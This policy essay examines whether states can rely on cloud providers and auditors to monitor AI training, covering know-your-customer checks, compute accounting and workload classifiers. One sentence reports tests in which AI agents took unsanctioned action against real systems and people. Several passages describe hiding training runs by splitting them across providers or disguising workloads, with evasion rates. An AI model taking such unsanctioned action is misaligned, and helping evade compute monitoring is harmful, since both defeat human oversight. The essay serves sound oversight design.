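# Relying on Cloud Providers and Private Auditors to Monitor AI Training

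## What a state would be delegating, and why it might

Developers train the most capable AI models in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Using this much computing power, or compute, leaves traces such as purchase records, power bills and invoices, so governments that want to know who is training what tend to start with the data centre. Some host states, the states where these data centres are located, employ hardly anyone who could interpret what happens inside them. They could rely on a private firm instead. One candidate is the compute provider, which runs the machines and makes them available to others or to its own AI teams. The largest providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. The other is a private auditor with accreditation, which is an authorised body's formal, revocable finding that the auditor is competent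 and independent. Whichever firm the state relies on for monitoring is its delegate.

No treaty that limits AI training is in force. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals on compute remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Proposals like theirs would give every member state monitoring duties, which raises the question of delegation.

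American export controls raise it sooner. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and its conditions on the chips still apply in data centres abroad (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Host states then face questions about who uses the machines, and Malaysia, for one, lacks the customer data to answer them.

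### What a monitor has to find out

Most proposals set a threshold, a number of operations beyond which a training run needs permission or becomes illegal. These thresholds vary widely. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny under domestic law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ and require approval and monitoring from 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement methods, notes that a monitor must check all compute above any such threshold, since any of it could be used for a violation.

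Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe three jobs for a monitor: locating AI chips, making sure that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model was genuine. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking what firms declare and searching for what they leave out. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide. They add know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and what the service is for. Together, these give a monitor five things to find out.

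| What the monitor must establish | Access | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large clusters are | Chip sales records, electricity data, entry to buildings | Supply-chain tracing, inspection, intelligence work |
| Who uses them | The provider's customer files | Checks on identity and ownership |
| Whether a job is training a model | Power and network readings, ideally code | Hardware and machine-learning engineering |
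| How much compute the job used | Chip counts, running times, usage logs | Compute accounting |
| Whether the developer keeps the rules that apply to it | Models, test results, documents, staff | Model testing, auditing, interviewing |

Baker and colleagues reason that a developer with something to hide will pick the check it is most likely to pass, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the least reliable check, however good the others are. A state with perfect records on its known data centres would still have a poor monitoring system if it could not find hidden ones.

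Compute accounting, the fourth row, multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the job achieves, and the running time. For example, a data centre might have 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. At half of peak speed, it performs 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. At 60 percent it needs fewer than 20 days, and at 40 percent about 29. A monitor who has counted the chips but doesn't know what share of peak speed they achieved can therefore be wrong by more than a week about when a run reached 10²⁴ operations. The same calculation explains why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues limit clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents, since 16 such chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

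Workload classification, which means telling a training run from other computing jobs, is harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar outside measurements would be enough to catch a state that is trying to cheat, though temporary access to code would help, because the monitor could then compare the readings with those from known jobs. Developers could also spread a run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that no single site stands out.

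Scher and Thiergart reviewed technical remedies, most of which need years of research before they can be used. They say that access can often substitute for technology, because inspectors can already enter a data centre, count the chips and put up cameras. But this takes labour, and somebody has to employ the inspectors.

### What the proposals leave to national authorities

Much of that work falls to the member states. Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party prohibits and prevents forbidden development within its own borders. The treaty would have its own technical body, but intelligence services and domestic law-enforcement agencies would find the existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. The limit is sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so police would have to recognise that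 three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed it. Member states other than the United States and China would also have little say at first, since those two would be the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council.

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should verify an agreement, whether government bodies or third parties. They expect the cloud provider or the host government to notice a violation sooner than an international verifier would, and they suggest that failure to report one could be a sign of complicity. A host state with no means of monitoring training could therefore come under suspicion for a run it never knew about.

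Even with enough staff, governments could not do the work alone. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the usual monitoring methods depend on compute providers cooperating with the authorities. If cooperation fails, they suggest, authorities could use surveillance to identify providers in their jurisdiction and could inspect facilities, either routinely or on suspicion, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may do under its convention.

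### Certifying the state instead of the firm

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check and certify jurisdictions themselves, modeled on the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. To be certified, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

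In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, the state would license models that take more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The operators of those data centres would account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. Providers would therefore be part of the monitoring system whatever the state's own capacity.

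Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states to build capable regulators, but call this "infeasible for smaller or less developed states". They propose that an international organisation monitor firms on a state's territory at the state's request and do the technical work, while the state keeps the power to punish. No such public body exists yet, so a host state that needs to satisfy trading partners in the meantime can delegate only to private firms.

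The certification design does not rule out a certifier accepting a private delegate. Trager and colleagues suggest that assessors look at whether a country's regulatory system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does with eleven outcomes in its reviews of controls on money laundering. Such an assessor would care somewhat more about whether frontier training runs are detected than about who employs the people detecting them.

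### The price of public expertise

Trager and colleagues list three costs a state would avoid by using an international monitor: setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date as standards change, and protecting the secrets it would hold. Delegating to a private company would avoid the same costs, but the state would have to pay the company's fees.

Money is only part of the difficulty, because specialists are scarce. The European Union's member states are rich and share a common statute, yet the EU's dedicated AI Office and the national authorities compete for staff in one of the fiercest labour markets there is, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The gap in expertise is widest for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the Office compares poorly with specialised private organisations. The national authorities also have to run regulatory sandboxes, schemes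 in which firms try out AI systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the task of building that capacity "formidable", since staff must combine technical knowledge with knowledge of law and fundamental rights.

A host state that opened its own laboratory to test frontier models would have to pay skilled staff and accept the risk of incidents during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates such models, disclosed cases in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The state would also need computing power. *An Evaluation Framework for National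 AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a government with substantial public compute can support independent testing directly, and that an experienced technical workforce changes what a state can inspect.

### Two delegates and three ways to lose them

A compute provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and it can take some measurements of what the chips are doing. It is therefore well placed to tell a state who uses a cluster and how much compute a job consumed. An auditor reads a developer's documents, interviews its staff and tests its systems, so it can judge whether the developer keeps its safety rules. Some data centres can't provide either kind of information by themselves. For example, a colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling for customers' own machines and sees little of what those machines run.

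Other work stays with the state under any arrangement. The state has to find undeclared clusters, since no provider can report on an undeclared cluster that belongs to someone else. When a developer splits a run among several providers, each provider sees part of it, and only an authority that receives all the reports can add up the parts. The state also keeps the power to fine and withdraw licences, and, as in shipping, it remains responsible for what its delegate does in its name.

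A delegate may fail through plain lack of skill or access. Three further faults concern whose interests it serves.

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. An auditor that visits the same developer for eight years could be captured without anyone being bribed. Its staff might come to share the developer's view of which risks are serious, some might hope for jobs there, and they might mention findings over lunch that they would once have put in the report. Trager and colleagues call industry capture an ever-present concern in standards bodies, some of which give each group of members equal votes to guard against it.

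The delegate has a conflict of interest from the first day, because it has a stake of its own in what it finds, whatever its relations with the firm it monitors. A cloud company that must report its largest customer for an unlicensed training run stands to lose that customer. If the run belongs to the cloud company's own AI team, the company is reporting on itself. Hans Blix, as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared this to a lift with a safety notice saying that the owner of the house had inspected it. In AI, the people who know how to monitor often work for firms that the rules would bind. The certification proposal had twelve authors, two of whom were Microsoft employees, though it carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent their employer's views.

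Divided loyalty concerns the government of the country where the delegate has its headquarters. An American provider might find a contractor of the American military training a very large model in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Even if the provider had no financial reason to keep quiet and wanted to honour its contract with the host state, an order from Washington could stop it from reporting what it found. Information could also leak to governments. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments may treat monitoring as a chance to learn about the most advanced firms in rival states.

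A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another. Rotating auditors every few years helps prevent capture but has no effect on a secrecy order. Paying the auditor from a public fund removes one conflict of interest, but its staff may still become too sympathetic to the firm.

### The case for delegation

Without a private delegate, many host states would realistically have no monitoring of AI training at all. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law. Almost none of the bodies these jurisdictions set up to evaluate AI have the power to act on their findings, and outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions places a binding duty of evaluation on model developers. A cloud provider could start with the customer and usage records it already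 needs for its business.

Private firms can also spread their costs across countries. Trager and colleagues expect economies of scale from a single monitor that serves many states. A hyperscaler with data centres on several continents, or an auditor with clients in many countries, could offer similar economies by using one trained team. It would also apply the same method in small and large states, which a small state could hardly arrange for itself, and governments could compare the results.

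A state might also delegate monitoring to protect developers' secrets. A developer has good reason to fear a new agency with weak computer security, because the agency would hold details of models that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. Trager and colleagues list poor national cybersecurity as one reason a state might delegate monitoring. A cloud provider already has the developer's work on its machines. If it reports only computing totals and customer identities to the state, few new people learn anything sensitive, and the developer has less reason to resist.

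Speed is another reason to rely on a cloud provider. The provider is already present during a training run, when the state can still order the run stopped, whereas an international inspectorate might arrive after the model is finished.

A state can delegate monitoring without losing its own expertise. Officials can learn how monitoring works from the reports they receive, and a host state with even a few engineers can ask for chip counts, running times and usage figures and redo the provider's compute calculation. This takes far fewer people than collecting the figures directly.

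## What cloud providers can see: the know-your-customer proposals

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States base its oversight of frontier AI on the records that cloud companies keep for billing. A provider would check the identity of any customer whose total use passed a set number of operations, and would report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Firms that spend tens of millions of dollars on one model could handle the paperwork, and smaller customers would be exempt.

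In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what else a provider could do and what data it would need. Both proposals are aimed at American regulators. Another host state could write the same duties into its own law or into a data centre's licence, but it would usually have less power over the company than the US government has.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

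As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines with guards, locks, firewalls and software updates. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough against opportunistic thieves, as long as the customer also takes care, but almost certainly not enough against state-backed hacking groups.

As a record keeper, the provider keeps its billing records, which takes little new technology. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate duty. In many cases a provider would disclose its records only when a law or a warrant required it, but it might have to report a large training run in advance. The difference matters to a host state with few experts, because a right to request records is of little use to officials who don't know which customer to ask about.

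The verifier has a more active role, which includes checking that customers are who they claim to be and that they use the machines as declared. For example, a developer might say that it is training several small models, none of which needs a permit. The provider would compare that claim with the developer's actual use and report any mismatch to the regulator.

A cloud provider can enforce rules by refusing service or cutting it off. Egan and Heim see this as the main advantage of the cloud over chip exports, since a provider can end remote access at any moment but nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. One simple rule would require providers to release a very large cluster only after the customer proves it has notified the government. Applying that rule would take hardly any technical judgment. However, closing an account is much easier than stopping one particular model within it,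 because the provider would have to read the customer's code or data to find the model.

### The data, layer by layer

Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with large and small providers, and on providers' privacy policies, to sort the available data into five layers.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, bank details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
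| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | The provider normally has nothing to check |

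Know-your-customer checks are meant to give cloud providers a better knowledge of who their customers are. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider obtain a company's proof of incorporation, registered address and directors' names, along with the personal details of everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would compare all this with government registers, ask what the compute is for and look into any subletting. Warning signs would include money of unclear origin, large flows of data to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

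Several of these checks rely on American lists, such as the Entity List of organisations under trade restrictions. A host state would have to decide whether its delegate should use those lists or its own.

Customers can fake much of the identity information that know-your-customer checks rely on. Shell companies hide their owners, and by 2024 websites were advertising images of fake identity cards, supposedly made with neural networks. Heim and colleagues reply that very few customers need enough compute to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each one thoroughly. Banks investigate risky clients in a similar way, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on them.

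Billing data is much harder to fake, because the provider itself supplies the machines. An order for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network suggests large-scale training. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, so the provider has time to check the customer before the work starts. But billing records cannot show how the customer divided the compute among jobs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, since developers try many versions first. A customer's total may therefore pass a threshold even if no single run comes close to it.

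The cluster and server layers help fill this gap. Chips tend to work at a fairly constant rate during training, whereas the load varies when a finished model answers users' requests. When customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they install all the software themselves, the provider still controls the network but has trouble measuring how hard the chips are working.

Cloud providers' contracts generally bar them from looking at customers' code and data, except to keep the cluster running or when the law compels it. A provider therefore normally can't confirm which data a developer used or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Microsoft cited this limit when explaining what it could see of an Israeli customer's activity.

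Confidential computing may reduce or increase what cloud providers can learn about a customer's work. It uses protected areas inside the chip to hide that work even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use the same hardware to prove a single fact, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

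### Adding up the compute

Compute accounting multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) and running time. It relies mainly on the billing layer. Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates, which assume a utilisation figure, from empirical ones, which use utilisation measured on the chips.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 35 percent utilisation. The cluster performs about 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it needs about 167 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

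A provider with only billing records doesn't know that the chips are running at 35 percent of full speed. At full speed, the customer would reach 10²⁶ operations on day 59, so before then the provider can rule out that the customer has passed the threshold. From day 59 until day 167, it can say only that the customer might have passed it. Billing records are therefore useful for clearing customers, and a host state could let its delegate ignore any customer who could not have reached the threshold even at full speed.

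Egan and Heim propose automatic warnings when a customer reaches, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In the example, these would come on about days 84 and 134. The provider would end access for any customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks.

Now suppose the customer splits the job evenly over four providers. Each sees 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, so no warning goes off. Bank customers have long split up cash in the same way, a practice called structuring, to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report a transaction.

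How easily a provider could notice the training run depends on how the customer splits it. A customer who uses the four providers one after another rents 20,000 chips from each for about 42 days. For this case, Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of use as well as the total. A provider that sees 20,000 chips working at this speed can tell that the customer is on course for 10²⁶ operations, even if the customer leaves after six weeks. But if the customer uses all four providers at once, with 5,000 chips at each, each provider sees only a quarter of that rate and would expect the job to take 668 days to reach the threshold. To conceal the run this way, the customer has to keep four separate sites working on one model.

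Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting a run among providers impractical. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies can supply shares that large. This argument is strong for a run of 10²⁷ operations but much weaker for one just over 10²⁶, which could be split between two providers.

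Providers could also compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, though the authorities have accepted the sharing of information on cyber threats. They mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

A host state could more simply require reports at a tenth of the threshold and add them up itself, but it would still miss any part of the run that took place in another country.

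### Telling training from other work

Adding up reports works better if each provider can also tell what kind of job it is hosting. Providers can classify workloads because training puts a different load on the machines from inference, the use of a finished model. Inference passes data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the model should change, and then updates the model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

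Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use such differences. It would first list the machine configurations large enough to train a frontier model and collect readings from known jobs on each. It would use these readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by type. Customers who rent one of these configurations would declare what they intend to do, and the provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result. If the two disagreed or the result was uncertain, staff would investigate.

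In 2024 the evidence for this was encouraging but thin. One classifier had recognised AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a small range of machines. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

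The later tests are stronger. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, recording nine readings a second that the chips produce anyway, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, which needed no access to the customer's code or data, told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other jobs as training.

They then tested the classifier over five rounds, disguising training as other work, retraining the classifier on the disguises and inventing new ones, and ended with 20 families of disguise. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each family out of its training in turn. It averaged 95.2 percent accuracy against customers who could not see how it worked. When customers knew how it worked, it caught between 43 and 87 percent of disguised training jobs. Jobs spread over several chips were much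 harder to disguise, and it caught at least 99.6 percent of them.

Frontier models train on thousands of chips at once, so the result for several chips is the most relevant. But the largest machines in the experiment had only eight. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable when a provider watches an ordinary cloud customer, who controls the software but not the underlying system. The assumption fails when the provider itself is hiding a training run from the state, because the provider can invent the readings or replay those of an innocent job.

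In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to identify what a chip was running without the operator's help. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Using only the current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. When tested on each disguise without having been trained on it, the classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the hardest one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding another rule raised the rate for the hardest one to at least 98 percent.

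Each probe reads only one chip, and somebody has to attach it and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to be on site continuously. Monitoring a cluster of 20,000 chips would require either many probes or a way of choosing chips that the operator could not predict.

A single meter on a building's power supply would be far cheaper. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

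Only one of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested worked. It concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with false alarms in one run out of a thousand. In small-scale training, hiding this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

These figures come from simulated data, in which one job draws about nine-tenths of the power used for AI work. Jobs other than training also set off the alarm if they have a similar rhythm. Still, the method might suit colocation operators, since they supply their customers' electricity.

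### The American draft rule of January 2024

The United States came close to making some of these checks compulsory. To counter malicious cyber activity, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in 2021 to make American cloud providers verify and record the identity of people applying for accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for providers to also report when a foreign customer used their services to train a very large model, provisionally defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations.

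The department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, verify all foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them, and report large foreign training runs to the department. The government could also have made them restrict or close accounts, but only for foreign customers or countries with a record of using American cloud services for cyberattacks. It would have had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model.

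An advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised the plan to identify every foreign customer, arguing that it would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive while doing little against cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues set that broader plan aside and defended checks on the few customers who use frontier amounts of compute. They also wanted to extend these checks to American customers, because the 2023 order relied on American developers to report their own training runs.

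The 2023 order also required firms to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and sufficiently fast networking. The 20,000 chips in the example above have a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of the reporting threshold, so their owner would not have had to report them even though they could pass the training threshold in under six months.

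The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when, as Rahman and Tajdari note, the government rescinded the 2023 order. That order had called for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks come from the 2021 order, which the rescission did not affect, so the department could still complete that part. Until it does, the proposed rule binds nobody. The government has since addressed the remote use of American chips through a separate November 2026 rule.

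Even a final version would have done little for a host state, because the reports would have gone to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for close allies, American providers could report to the government of the country where the customer is based. That would ease disputes over privacy, but a state where only the data centre was located would still need its own reporting rule to receive anything.

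### What banks learned

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Other banks then reported much more, and their customers became more evasive.

Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should be ready early on to impose penalties large enough to matter, while also coaching firms on compliance. A $500,000 fine from a host state would not deter a company that spends billions on data centres, but losing its operating licence might.

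The banks also bore most of the cost. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. The 2024 budget allotted $229 million to the federal agency that receives their reports, less than one percent of that amount. This saving makes delegation attractive to a government, although the banks' customers presumably pay some of the cost.

Critics of the banking rules argue that heavy fines lead banks to report too many customers. A bank can be fined heavily for overlooking a criminal but usually faces no penalty for reporting an honest customer, so its safest course is to report whenever it has the slightest doubt. Investigators then have to search through a mass of useless reports for the few that matter.

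Cloud providers could also over-report. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten of them are undeclared training runs. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would flag nearly all ten, but also about 30 innocent jobs. Three out of four reports would be wrong even if the provider were not overcautious. A small agency could probably look into 40 cases a year, but it could not keep up if fear of a fine led the provider to report every job that looked at all unusual.

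Providers have a commercial interest in flagging fewer jobs. The classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and someone has to set the threshold for flagging it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold, to catch every run, and a provider to prefer a high one, to avoid troubling legitimate customers. A host state that leaves this choice to the provider lets it decide how many violations to overlook. The state could instead set the threshold in its rules and ask the provider to submit its own investigation of each case with the report.

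### When the provider is also the developer

Know-your-customer checks rely on the provider and customer being separate firms with different interests, but often they aren't. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. When Heim and colleagues were writing, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon had similar ties to Anthropic, which also had a partnership with Google. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such investments and partnerships.

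A hyperscaler can therefore be a developer's cloud provider, investor and competitor at once. Reporting a developer it has invested in may delay a model it expects to profit from. It may also gain from reporting a rival if the report delays the rival's model. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners.

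The problem is worst for clusters that a company uses only for its own models, because all the data that the know-your-customer proposals rely on is either missing or under that company's control. There is no outside customer to identify and no invoice paid by a second party. The cluster and its servers still produce readings, but the company controls the software that reports them.

In 2023, Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their own compute use under the same scheme, but left this to further research. Covering in-house compute would probably have required a new executive order, since the 2021 order dealt only with cloud services.

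Heim and colleagues define compute providers to include firms that supply only themselves, so a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They recommend spot checks on whether providers have declared their clusters, and a register of chip sales that a regulator could compare with the declarations. They also suggest that the state license providers, which could lose their licence or their access to the newest chips if they broke the rules. Whistleblower schemes would encourage employees to come forward, and competition law could limit the partnerships that create the strongest temptation to collude. For in-house clusters, they consider direct inspection by the regulator.

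These are sensible answers for the United States, which has a large civil service and influence over who gets advanced chips. Many host states have neither. Inspections, licensing and a chip register all require expertise within government, and these states rely on a provider because they lack it. Egan and Heim expected even the American government to know less than the companies it would supervise, and advised it to bring in outside experts to guard against capture.

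Measurement from outside would require somewhat less of such a state. The state could license data centres on condition that they have a power meter on the incoming supply, whether the operator rents out its chips or uses them itself. An operator could not falsify the readings by changing its own software, and one trained team could analyse the data from several sites. The state would still have to protect the meters from tampering and find the cause of each alarm. If the operator blamed a harmless job with a similar pattern of power use, someone independent would have to inspect the site.

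## Malaysia and Singapore under the American remote-access rule

In the early 2020s the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of those chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of the chips to China, but renting was easier and appeared to be legal. A company in Beijing that could not buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet.

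In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not say whether this covered a chip that stayed in Malaysia but was used by a Chinese tenant. The bureau had also advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In 2025 it issued guidance that sellers still needed a licence for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad. The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing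 Items*.

An operator who traced a tenant's ownership to China in 2025 could therefore reasonably have kept the tenant. Even a thorough customer check would have made little difference, because no clear rule specified what an operator had to do about Chinese ownership.

The *Wall Street Journal* described one such arrangement in June 2025. Three months earlier, engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its dealers started asking more questions about Singaporean customers, the Malaysian data centre asked for a Malaysian tenant instead, so the company set one up with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. If this account is right, the data centre knew who its customer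 was and helped make the paperwork look local. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a domestic law.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026 and published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, though the public could still comment for 60 days. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

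The main control applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran, as well as Cambodia and Burma, which belong with Malaysia to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A large amount of compute means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the American measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips concerned.

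American export law defines knowledge broadly enough to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by failing to ask. A note in the rule also requires the seller to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to hand them to the bureau. These checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. The bureau's reason, quoted in the National Law Review commentary, is to keep companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

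If a data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the seller must treat this as a red flag. If the seller goes ahead without resolving it, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use.

Suppose an operator in the Philippines orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and its main tenant, a company registered in Singapore, will use 800 of them. The tenant belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. If the operator checks only the registration, it finds a Singaporean customer. If it traces the ownership to Shenzhen and reports this, the seller needs a licence. If it stops at the Cayman Islands, the seller doesn't know who owns the holding company and probably needs a licence anyway. The operator therefore gains nothing from a superficial check if the seller reads the file with some care.

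This is a good way to make private firms do the monitoring, because a data centre that keeps its customers secret will struggle to buy chips. The banks described earlier began to report properly only after a regulator fined one of them, but a chip seller has a reason to ask about a data centre's customers from the first order. However, the seller also wants to complete the sale, and it is the first to judge whether the answers are good enough.

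A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that switching to the restricted use later will require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre then starts serving a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Data centres that were already providing such access when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may lose access to future exports.

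The rule exempts access used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Anyone who relies on this exemption must file a notice with the bureau. Verifying that the exemption applies would require knowing what the chips are running, but cloud contracts generally bar providers from looking at customers' code.

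According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when a customer from an unlisted country uses the compute to train models that it then provides to a company from a listed one. To notice this, a data centre operator would have to know who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information.

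### Five countries and an exemption

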